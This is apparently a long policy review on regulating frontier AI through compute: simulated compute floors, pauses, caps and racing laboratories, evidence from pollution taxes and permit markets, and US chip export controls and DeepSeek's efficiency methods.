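A laboratory that already puts most of its compute into capability research loses little time by giving up one more percentage point of its compute from that research. Anthropic may be an example. In the first half of 2026, 73% or more of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64% research share at which Gan finds that taking compute from capability research loses less time in every case than taking it from elsewhere. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

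Gan's assumption about the value of service is a bigger problem for the view that laboratories should take compute from customers rather than from capability research. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the amount of service customers receive, but short-run estimates of demand for AI tokens suggest that it levels off much faster. Using a curve based on those estimates raises the model's threshold to nearly 60,000%. Demand may be more flexible in the long run, but the available evidence supports slowing capability research more strongly than the 63.5% threshold does.

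A regulator might have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Among rules with constant shares, choosing without this knowledge adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk in ten of the 13 technologies tested. The increase reaches 5.9 points in the main case when safety work also advances capability. Safety work then makes up for some of the lost progress, so a regulator who knew this could have required more of it without exceeding the limit on lost service.

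### Rules for laboratories that race

The simulations so far assumed a single laboratory that obeyed its rule and had no interests of its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the model to three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hoped to gain. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75.0% risk of catastrophe.

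Requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its compute into safety research lowers the risk to 53.6%. A common rule on the share of compute used for capability research lowers the risk to 4.1% by lengthening the takeoff period to 69 months.

Under the safety requirement, the risk would be lower, at about 46% by the model's equations, if capability research were still at 50%. The higher figure in the race suggests that laboratories respond to the extra safety by moving faster. The requirement doesn't stop them, because they can take compute from customers for both safety and capability research.

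The common rule would also nearly halt capability research. For takeoff to last 69 months, each laboratory would have to limit this research to about 0.06% of its compute. The rule maximises the three laboratories' combined payoff, which doesn't include what customers lose by waiting for better models. The gap between 53.6% and 4.1% therefore mostly shows how much risk remains when a rule doesn't limit speed, not that a moderate limit on capability research would achieve nearly as much as the common rule.

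In the model, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes mostly from competition for the prize and partly from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Removing the competition before the second cause closes more than 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65%. These figures depend on an assumption that the laboratories choose to put 50% of their compute into capability research, because Gan sets the strength of the competition to produce that choice. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that choice.

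Two other recent models make different assumptions about where safety comes from. As Gan summarises it, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) has firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh have two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises whatever they do. Both firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder if they can hide their capabilities.

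The effect of a compute cap depends on these assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cap could slow the firms without harming safety, because nothing the firms do affects safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed and safety draw on the same resources, so a cap could reduce both. They also find that firms emphasize speed more when there are more competitors, which complicates the case for tradable quotas that help small developers compete.

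### Rules that work when nobody knows how safety research works

Gan tests six rules on ten versions of the safety technology, all of which start from a 75% risk at full speed. In some versions, safety research is less productive or its lessons fade as models become more capable. In others, it helps capability research, becomes more productive over time, or leaves danger that continues after the takeoff period. The safety floor causes no delay. Each of the other rules delays some milestone by up to 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if US development stopped.

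| Rule | What the laboratory does | Change in risk across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserves minimum shares for safety and customers, leaving about 8% for capability research in the main version | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with safety research | Stops capability research for about a year and gives its compute to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Safety floor alone | Moves compute from customers to safety, with no delay | Falls by 7 to 44 points |
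| Pause with all compute for customers | Stops both kinds of research for about a year | Falls by 6 to 17 points |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down when the monthly hazard reaches a limit | From a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |
| Older models for research | Does its research with models from many months earlier | From a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |

Compute floors and the pause with safety research are the most dependable rules, lowering risk by at least 15 points in all ten versions of the simulation because they move compute into safety research early. The ceiling raises risk in four of the ten versions because it starts to slow the laboratory only around month 13, when the models are already dangerous to deploy. The rule requiring older models for research has a similar problem, because it causes the most delay when progress is fastest.

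Late delay often fails because an extra month reduces less hazard and adds more risk as the takeoff period goes on. At the start, the remaining hazard adds up to 1.39. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.12 of it, while waiting adds only 0.002 because the first model is fairly safe. By the end, almost no hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce, and each month with the strongest model is very dangerous. With the usual safety share, an extra month raises total risk if it comes after month 15.9.

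The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view of timing, arguing that slowing down is most useful late in the takeoff period, because more capable AI could help with alignment research. Its example of compute floors requires 70% for customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety work helps capability research as much as another 5% would, making the effective research share 10%. In Gan's model, that share would stretch the 18 months to about 28. The group projects that such floors would gain most of their extra time at low levels of capability, which it considers a drawback. Under the rule requiring older models, it expects faster progress than under the floors at low levels and slower progress at high levels.

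The disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive. When the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff period, the ceiling lowers risk by 65 points and the floors by 63. So the AI Futures Project could be right about late delay, but only if stronger models help with safety research before they become too dangerous. The project's proposed ceiling would also encourage companies to use safer designs, whereas Gan's simulated laboratory responds to the ceiling only by slowing down and moving compute to safety.

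A regulator could try to time a pause to benefit from both effects. Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best if it begins immediately and safety knowledge keeps its value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best starting date moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then gains only about 3 points over starting immediately. If productivity stays constant while half of the knowledge fades, waiting for the best date gains almost nothing.

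The rules also differ in what they leave uncertain. A fixed compute share determines how long development takes, but the remaining risk depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling limits the monthly hazard but not the delay. In the simulation, the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Gan compares the choice between these rules with Weitzman's choice between a fixed price and a fixed quantity.

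A government can guarantee both the ceiling and a delay of no more than 12 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the main case. One workable plan requires at least 69%. The laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers receive nothing for 30 months.

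If safety research has no effect, the compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 points, because they only make the laboratory spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory's compute keeps growing while it waits with a weak model, and it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a sudden burst of progress is no more dangerous than the same progress spread over more months.

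A foreign rival can also reverse these results. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a ceiling or a rule requiring older models can lower the risk at home but raise it worldwide if another country keeps racing. Both rules slow the leading country late in the takeoff period, when models are very capable and its rival can catch up, whereas compute floors spread the delay over the whole period.

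### What a general compute cap would do

All these rules divide a growing supply of compute among uses. Gan doesn't simulate a tax, cap or quota that reduces the total, but the equations can be used for that.

Suppose a cap halves all of a laboratory's compute from the start, and the smaller total continues to double every six months. Capability research gets half as many chips, so the laboratory needs *T* months to finish, where

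2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The right-hand side is about 3.59, so *T* is about 22 months. The delay is only four months because a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety research also loses half its chips under a general cap, but in the model safety knowledge grows as fast as before, because its growth depends on the *share* of compute that safety research receives, which is still 5%. Since the cap slows capability research, safety research has four extra months, and the simulated risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 66%.

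This result assumes that capability research depends on the *amount* of compute and safety research does not. If safety research also does, with the same square-root returns, halving all compute slows both by the same factor. The laboratory then reaches any given capability level having done as much compute-based safety research as it would have without the cap. The delay adds only knowledge that needs no compute, while the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models.

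The table applies Gan's equations to four cases under three assumptions about safety learning. As in Gan's comparison of technologies, the risk without a limit starts at 75% in each version. In the middle column of risks, half of safety learning initially depends on the amount of compute and the other half needs none.

| Policy | Takeoff (months) | Risk if the share matters | Risk if half depends on the amount | Risk if all depends on the amount |
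|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| All compute halved | 22 | 66% | 72% | 77% |
| Total halved, but safety keeps its original chips | 22 | 54% | 55% | 46% |
| All compute halved, and capability methods become twice as efficient | 18 | 75% | 85% | 93% |
| Compute frozen at its starting amount | 32 | 63% | 79% | 91% |

Whether a general cap helps therefore depends on the assumption about safety learning. If the share matters, freezing compute lowers the risk by 12 points. If only the amount matters, freezing compute raises the risk by 16 points, because the laboratory spends almost twice as long in the takeoff period without learning any more about safety by each stage. A tax or quotas that reduced compute by the same amount would have the same effect in the model.

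Protecting safety research from the cut helps under all three assumptions. In the third row, total compute is still halved, but customers give up a little more compute so that safety research can keep its chips. Exempting safety compute also helped in Jensen and colleagues' race model, where safety depends on the amount of compute.

Induced innovation could make a general cap much worse. Gan acknowledges that a laboratory with limited compute might invest in regaining its speed, but leaves this out of the simulations. The fourth row assumes that better methods return capability research to its original pace while safety research has only half its original chips. If all safety learning depends on the amount of compute, the risk rises to 93%. Equally large improvements in safety methods would bring it back to 75%.

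There are arguments for both assumptions about safety learning. If researchers need to retrain or test the newest models, each experiment takes more compute as models grow. A laboratory with half as much compute might also build smaller models, so its safety team could run as many experiments as before with the same share of compute. But in the simulated scenario, AI does much of the research. Half as many chips would then run roughly half as many automated safety researchers, so the amount of compute would matter whatever the safety team's share.

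In one of Gan's ten versions, half of safety learning scales with the amount of compute. The compute floors then lower risk by 71 points instead of 59, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 68 instead of 55, because total compute keeps growing during the delay and speeds up safety research. So if the amount of compute matters, the case for reserving compute for safety is stronger and the case for a general cap is weaker.

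## Laboratory experiments and data from pollution taxes and permits

The models discussed so far assume that companies work out what a policy makes profitable and then do it. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to act as regulated firms in experiments, and by studying how real firms responded to pollution taxes and permits. No compute tax or quota is in force, so this section relies on evidence about pollution.

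The evidence covers both the invention of new technologies, which researchers usually measure through patents or research spending, and the adoption of existing ones. A policy can have a large effect on one and almost none on the other.

### Students as polluting firms

In theory, a small firm has the same incentive to adopt a cleaner technology whether it buys its permits or receives them free. Camacho-Cuena, Requate and Waichman (2012), in *Investment Incentives under Emission Trading*, tested this with 162 students in Kiel, Germany. Each session had 18 students, who played firms of five types. Without regulation, the dirtiest type would emit 20 units and the cleanest 12. Any firm could pay 580 coins to install a technology that lowered its unregulated emissions to 7 units.

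Cutting the first unit of emissions cost a firm 10 coins, the second 20, and so on. At the predicted permit price of 60 coins, every firm would cut 6 units with either technology, so the new technology only changed how many permits a firm needed. The dirtiest firms would need 13 fewer permits, saving 780 coins, and the next type 11 fewer, saving 660. The middle type would save only 540, less than the technology cost. So the two dirtiest types should invest and the others shouldn't, whether or not their permits were free.

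The students played six rounds under one of three schemes. In the table, efficiency is the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost.

| Scheme | Investment choices that matched the prediction | Efficiency of investment | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioned permits | 77% | 92% | 83% |
| Free permits, resold in an auction | 85% | 93% | 86% |
| Free permits, traded one at a time | 80% | 92% | 85% |

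The differences in investment and overall efficiency are not statistically significant, which fits the theory. But the experiment had only three sessions per scheme, and the students in each session all affected one another, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Before the permit rounds, the students played four rounds under a tax. In the last tax round, about 10% of their investment choices were mistakes, while 15% to 23% of their choices under permits departed from the prediction. This weakly suggests that people invest more accurately when they know the price. However, the tax rounds were meant as practice and always came first, and a choice that departs from the prediction under permits may be a sensible response to other people's mistakes.

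Bernold (2014), in *Taxes, Trading, or Both?*, compared a tax, permit trading, and a staged policy that began as a tax and later became a permit market. Firms under a new permit scheme have to invest before they know what permits will cost, and a tax removes that uncertainty for a while. The staged policy led to lower compliance costs and higher efficiency than permit trading alone. A government that wanted compute quotas could begin with a tax, though AI laboratories would still have to guess the later quota price.

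In the Kiel experiment, trading went less well than investment. When permits were given out free, they traded at about 10% above the price implied by the students' investments, and too few changed hands. Where students could trade one permit at a time, over a quarter of the trades were speculative, meaning that the same person bought and sold in one round. Speculators earned less on average than everyone else. Professional buyers of compute would probably make fewer mistakes, but a market with only a few large laboratories has problems that a market of 18 small firms doesn't have.

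*Investment Decisions and Emissions Reductions* (Gangadharan, Farrell and Croson, 2005) found that participants invested too much in cleaner technology and, when they could bank permits for later use, banked too many. Neither tendency worsened when the cap fell over time. With compute quotas, banking may create a problem beyond inefficiency, because a developer could save up quotas for one very large training run.

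### When the investment is research

In an experiment at Purdue University, 160 students faced research that might fail, whereas the technology in Kiel always worked. Each of the 20 sessions had eight firms, half with high costs of cutting emissions and half with low costs. The firms bought permits at auction in ten sessions and received them free in the other ten.

A student who put *x* units into research paid *x*²/25 and had a chance of *x*/(50 + *x*) of succeeding. Success made each unit of emissions 50 cheaper to cut. If everyone had calculated correctly, each student would have chosen 30 units, which cost 36 and gave a 37.5% chance of success. Instead, the students averaged 51.8 units with auctioned permits and 45.3 with free ones. One possible reason is that investing too little was three to four times as costly, at the margin, as investing too much.

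The difference in research levels between auctioned and free permits is statistically significant, contrary to the prediction that both would have the same effect. But the resulting difference in the chance of success is small. At the average research levels, the chance is 51% with auctioned permits and 48% with free ones, while the cost of research is about 107 and 82, respectively.

The usual explanation is that successful research lowers the permit price, which benefits every firm at an auction but reduces sellers' income when permits are free. But the low-cost firms, which were the natural sellers when permits were free, invested more than the high-cost firms under both schemes. This makes the explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, since sellers might have invested even more at an auction.

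The Kiel and Purdue results may be compatible. The students in Kiel adopted an existing technology in a market of 18 firms, while those at Purdue tried to invent a new one in a market of eight, where each firm had more influence on the price. The Purdue experiment also had over three times as many sessions per scheme, so it was better able to detect a modest difference. If the difference carries over to AI laboratories, auctioned compute quotas would lead to somewhat more research into saving compute. A government trying to slow the growth of AI capabilities might see that as a drawback of auctions.

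A price floor could have a similar drawback. In another laboratory market, firms invested more in lowering their costs when permits had a minimum price, because they could count on the savings being worth something.

Free quotas also give companies a reason to exaggerate their needs. Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues found in *Tell the Truth or Not?* that firms overstated their maximum emissions when permits were free and understated them when permits were costly. Firms almost always told the truth under a more elaborate scheme designed by Montero. A regulator that gave away compute quotas based on what each AI lab said it needed should expect labs to overstate their needs.

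### A race between pairs of players

Pollution experiments do not include the pressure to beat a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, a player moved forward by 1 step with safe development or 1.5 steps with unsafe development, which also gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, and tied players received 50 each.

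A player who won or tied could still lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. This works somewhat like an expected fine for unsafe development, although the loss came from chance and not from a regulator.

In the preregistered comparison, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had almost no effect on how often people chose unsafe development. People chose it somewhat more often with a 10% maximum than at the higher levels, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

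The rules of the game may partly explain the weak response. The table shows a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player is unsafe every round, the rival never | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| One player is unsafe for one round, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

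When the maximum risk is 90%, developing unsafely in every round works very badly, but a single unsafe round against a safe rival works very well. It wins the race by half a step and adds only a 10% chance of a setback, although the rival can respond, and then both players face more risk. A penalty proportional to the number of violations therefore does little to deter the first violation, even though that violation may decide the race. A real regulator could avoid this problem with a large fixed penalty for any violation, or with a limit that makes the extra half step impossible.

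The "falling behind" in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers didn't plan in advance. When the race was level, players who had just developed safely had nearly twice the odds of developing unsafely in the next round if their rival had just developed unsafely. When both had just developed safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of developing unsafely by about a quarter. This second result is fragile because it is barely significant in one version of the analysis, not significant in another, and has the opposite sign for players who had just developed unsafely themselves. In the statistical model the researchers had registered, neither result quite reaches significance at the usual 5% level.

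The experiment gives some support to the race models' assumption that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but it didn't test a cap or a tax. A project at Teesside University, where Han works, planned to test penalties, rewards and safety agreements in similar experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han still list liability, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as future work.

Experiments on legal liability come closest to testing penalties. In one, making firms liable for accidents increased their spending on prevention, but by much less than theory predicted, because participants took far more precautions without liability than a selfish firm would. Managers of AI labs may also care about harm they would never have to pay for, but relying on this would be risky, since participants in such experiments don't answer to shareholders.

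### Sulphur scrubbers and leaded petrol

Firms have far more money at stake than the students in laboratory experiments do, but nobody assigns firms to policies at random. Each field study therefore depends on finding a believable comparison.

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Before 1990, US rules effectively forced new coal plants to install one, typically requiring them to remove 90% of the sulphur. A 1990 law added tradable permits for sulphur emissions, with trading from 1995. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2003) combined scrubber patents with data on how scrubbers performed in individual plants.

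Patenting peaked before permit trading began, but the earlier inventions mostly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while inventions after 1990 made them remove a larger share of the sulphur. Suppose a plant's coal would release 100 tonnes without a scrubber. Removing 95 tonnes instead of 90 earned the plant nothing under the old rule, but left it with five more permits to sell under the permit scheme.

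So permits changed the direction of invention without increasing the amount. The amount fell partly because permits let plants choose how to cut emissions, and many switched to low-sulphur coal, which shrank the market for scrubbers. The study's main weakness is that it compares the years before and after the law without a similar group of plants that the law didn't cover. Scrubbers were also a maturing technology by 1990, so patenting might have slowed anyway.

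In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell (2003) studied when US refineries installed isomerisation between 1971 and 1995. This process raises petrol's octane rating without lead, which refineries used to add for that purpose. The government tightened the limits on lead over many years, and for part of the 1980s refineries could trade the right to use it.

Refineries installed more of this equipment as the limits became stricter. Compared with the years when each refinery had to meet the limit by itself, trading shifted installation toward refineries that could replace lead cheaply. Those with higher costs could buy lead rights instead, which is how trading is supposed to save money. Comparing the two kinds of refinery makes this study stronger than a simple before-and-after test. But the government also tightened the limits sharply while trading was in force, so separating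 the effect of trading from that of the stricter limits depends on the statistical model.

### The European carbon market

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. It covers power stations and factories above certain sizes, so one company can be regulated while a similar company with a slightly smaller boiler is not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used these size thresholds to match regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar patenting records before 2005.

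"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change: Evidence from the European Carbon Market" estimates that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10%. Their other patenting didn't fall, so the market seems to have increased their total innovation as well as shifting it toward low-carbon technology. Across Europe, the market raised low-carbon patenting by only about 1%, because companies outside the scheme filed most of these patents and didn't noticeably respond.

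Matching makes companies similar only in ways that researchers can observe. The largest power companies, which may have responded most, are also hard to match because almost all of them were regulated. The lack of unregulated companies for comparison would be a serious problem for AI, since a compute cap would probably cover every frontier laboratory.

*Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) applied a similar method to more than 400 British companies. Regulated companies filed more low-carbon patents and spent more on research, but they didn't clearly lower their emissions per unit of output in the short run. The carbon price seems to have encouraged invention before adoption.

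A more recent paper, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025), uses official records on French manufacturers to estimate that the European carbon market cut regulated firms' emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable loss of output. The firms invested in equipment that lowered their emissions per unit of production. The French and British results could both be right, because the firms and the data differ, but the British results are no longer enough to conclude that the market produced ideas without changing factories.

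A more sceptical review, *The effect of carbon pricing on technological change for full energy decarbonization* (Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli, 2021), examined studies of several carbon prices and found short-run changes, such as switching fuels in existing plants, but no convincing effect on the technologies needed to eliminate emissions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect. A 10% rise in patents among regulated firms is a real response to a price that was often low, but it is much too small to transform an energy system.

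### Fuel prices and car patents

The clearest evidence that prices redirect research comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compared patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles with patents on combustion engines. Carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in the German fuel price matters more to a company that depends on Germany than to one that sells mainly in Japan. The study calculated a fuel price for each company, weighted by the markets in which it had been active, and tracked how the company's patents changed.

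When a company's fuel price was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer combustion-engine patents. A company that would otherwise file 100 clean patents and 300 combustion-engine patents would instead file about 110 and 282, so its research would become cleaner but its total would fall from 400 to about 392. Companies with a history of clean patents also kept producing more of them, which supports the assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' model that researchers build on what their field already knows.

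The main weakness of this inference is that countries with expensive fuel may also have adopted other policies that favour clean cars. Tracking each company over time and controlling for such policies reduces this doubt but can't remove it. Fuel prices also change for reasons other than tax, and companies may respond differently to a lasting tax than to a jump in the oil price.

Drivers pay for fuel, but the inventors in this study work for carmakers. A compute tax would affect chip designers in a similar way, because laboratories would pay the tax and want chips that do more per dollar of tax. A tax on electricity would give designers more reason to save power, while a tax on each chip would give them a reason to make every chip larger and more powerful.

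### A charge that goes back to the firms

In 1992, Sweden began to charge large combustion plants 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. It returned nearly all the money to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produced, so the industry as a whole paid almost nothing. Suppose that plants emit an average of 50 kilograms to produce a certain amount of energy. Each plant that produces that amount gets 2,000 kronor back. A plant that emits 60 kilograms pays 2,400 kronor and loses 400 overall, while one that emits 40 pays 1,600 and gains 400.

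According to the OECD's *Taxation, Innovation and the Environment* (2010), the share of firms with technology to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later. These firms adopted equipment that already existed. The increase isn't really comparable with the far smaller responses reported in the patent studies, because plants can buy equipment much faster than engineers can invent it.

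The Swedish evidence has no good control group. The plants knew the charge was coming, and many also faced local emission limits that could have led them to buy the same equipment. The charge also required continuous metering, which by itself can help operators find better settings for a boiler. Metering under a compute tax might similarly help laboratories find idle chips.

The refund makes a high charge easier for an industry to accept, but it also gives firms a reason to keep their methods secret. If a plant shows its rivals how to emit less, average emissions fall, the pool of money shrinks and the plant's own refund falls. For compute, the harder choice is what to base the refund on. A refund proportional to the tokens a laboratory sold would reward it for getting more output from every chip, and would largely cancel the tax's pressure to produce less. A refund based on safety research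 would reward the work the government wants, but laboratories would relabel other work as safety.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

Some of this evidence should apply to AI compute. In the field studies, firms responded to a price or limit by looking for ways to use less of whatever had become expensive. The laboratory experiments and the evidence from refineries both suggest that permit trading can steer investment to the firms that gain most from investing. There is no obvious reason why AI laboratories would be less responsive than refineries.

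But a compute tax falls on an input, whereas Sweden could measure pollution directly at the chimney. Lead and fuel are also inputs, but the amount used is a good measure of the harm. A predictable share of the lead in petrol came out of the exhaust, and a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. Compute is a poorer measure of harm because a chip-hour can go to training a dangerous model, testing whether that model is dangerous, or translating a hotel's website.

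If Kerr and Newell's result applies to compute, tradable quotas would move compute-saving methods to the laboratories that can use them most cheaply. Those may not be the laboratories whose extra capability does least harm. Popp's result is more encouraging, because it shows that inventors worked on removing sulphur once removal earned money. But the permits Popp studied covered sulphur emissions, whereas compute quotas would limit an input, as permits for coal would.

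The delay between invention and adoption is probably much shorter in AI than in pollution control. A power company may need years to plan and build a scrubber, while an AI lab can use a better training method in its next run, and so can any rival that learns of it. A given amount of invention induced by a compute policy could therefore offset the policy's effect faster than the pollution data suggest.

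That invention would also be harder to measure. Aghion and colleagues could sort patents into electric motors and combustion engines, but AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, and one training technique can make a model both more obedient and more useful, so it can't be sorted as neatly. Outsiders might have no reliable way to detect a compute tax shifting research towards safety by 10%, the size of the effect that fuel prices had on clean cars.

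## Evidence from restrictions on AI compute itself

Since 2022, US export controls have limited which AI chips Chinese developers can buy, making them the closest existing equivalent to a compute cap. They offer some evidence of how developers respond to scarce chips, although the rules changed often and companies found ways around them. Laboratories have also published a few figures on their own compute, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training.

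### A limit that kept changing

In October 2022, the United States stopped sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100, its best chip at the time, but exchanged data less than half as fast. A year later, the government stopped considering data-exchange speed, which extended the ban to the H800, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024, the government added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

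The Biden administration then tried something closer to non-tradable quotas. A January 2025 rule would have limited most countries to importing roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

After that, the US moved from banning chip sales to China toward allowing them for a fee. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in August to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would allow the stronger H200 for a 25% cut. The rules that followed in January 2026 also limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers, so the H200 was subject to both a charge and a cap. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the US allowed.

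The controls do not fully cap Chinese companies' compute, because they restrict exports and not use. A company could stockpile chips before a deadline, rent them in a third country, buy smuggled ones or turn to domestic suppliers. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the developer DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first rules took effect. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much the controls limited each one's compute, so it is hard to tell how the companies' behaviour varied with the tightness of the limit.

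### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual example of what developers can achieve with scarce compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the cost of buying chips, so it is a poor estimate of the total cost of developing the model.

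V3 uses less compute than its size suggests because it is sparse. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but a component called a router picks a few specialised parts of the network to process each token, so only 37 billion parameters are used per token. Each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as it would in a model one-eighteenth the size.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. A model normally stores a set of numbers for every token it has processed, and these can fill a chip's memory during long conversations. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. In the company's previous model, V2, this cut the memory used by 93% compared with an older DeepSeek model, so one chip could serve more customers at once.

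Low-precision training saves memory and time. V3 did most of its heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers rather than the 16-bit numbers developers had commonly used, and kept higher precision for steps where rounding errors would build up.

The engineers also worked around the H800's slow connections. They prevented the router from sending any token to more than four machines, and they reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data so that the others could keep calculating.

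### Whether scarcity was the cause

Bornstein and Bedi attribute DeepSeek's methods to the shortage of chips. A 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, partly supports this. He said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

The workaround for slow connections is the best evidence, because it addresses the feature that the 2022 rules made worse. A company with H100s would have had much less reason to devote 15% of every chip to moving data. The other methods are weaker evidence. The H800 matched the H100 in memory capacity and in the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, so the controls didn't make either scarcer on each chip. A general chip shortage would still have made these methods valuable, but so would a wish to sell AI services cheaply.

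Developers not subject to export controls were also using some of these ideas. Google researchers published large sparse models years before DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral released one in December 2023. Bornstein and Bedi themselves mention that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, and Google had plenty of chips.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly fit the existing trend in AI costs. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 came out several months after somewhat better American models. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he has reasons to play down its achievement, but anyone who accepts his estimate should expect a cheap model of V3's quality around then. Liang said in 2024 that the best Chinese developers might need up to four times as much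 compute as foreign ones for the same result. If so, almost two years of scarcity had not yet made them more efficient overall than foreign developers.

A convincing test of whether the restrictions sped up progress would compare similar developers with and without them, before and after each rule, as economists did for the European carbon market. American laboratories would be an imperfect comparison group because they are short of chips too. Customer demand exceeds Anthropic's available compute, according to a company filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. The controls probably influenced which efficiency problems DeepSeek worked on, but the case that they raised the overall rate of progress is much weaker.

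The claims about DeepSeek concern capability and cost, so they don't show how scarcity affected safety research. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This gap can't be attributed to the chip shortage, because training a model to refuse requests takes little compute compared with building it, and DeepSeek also faced different laws, customers and public expectations. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how much safety work Chinese laboratories did before and after the controls were imposed.

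### How fast a cap would have to fall

To hold effective compute constant, a government has to lower a compute cap as fast as algorithmic efficiency grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of that growth and gets about 2.5 times a year. The table shows how a cap that starts at 100 units would have to fall under each estimate, two round figures and a much higher estimate.

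| What the estimate measures | Efficiency growth per year | Cut in the cap each month | Cap after one year | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods that help equally at any scale | × 1.09 | 0.7% | 92 | 77 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | × 2.5 | 7.4% | 40 | 6.3 |
| Compute to train language models, 2012–2023 | × 2.7 | 7.9% | 37 | 5.1 |
| Compute to run open models, 2024–2025 | × 3.2 | 9.3% | 31 | 3.0 |
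| Round figure | × 3 | 8.7% | 33 | 3.7 |
| Round figure | × 6 | 13.9% | 17 | 0.5 |
| "Catch-up" progress, high estimate | × 60 | 28.9% | 1.7 | 0.0005 |

To hold effective compute constant, a cap on physical compute has to halve every seven or eight months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and every four or five months if efficiency grows sixfold. If a government adjusted the cap once a year, effective compute would grow to three or six times its target before each adjustment, depending on the rate. Quarterly adjustments would limit the overshoot to 32% or 57%.

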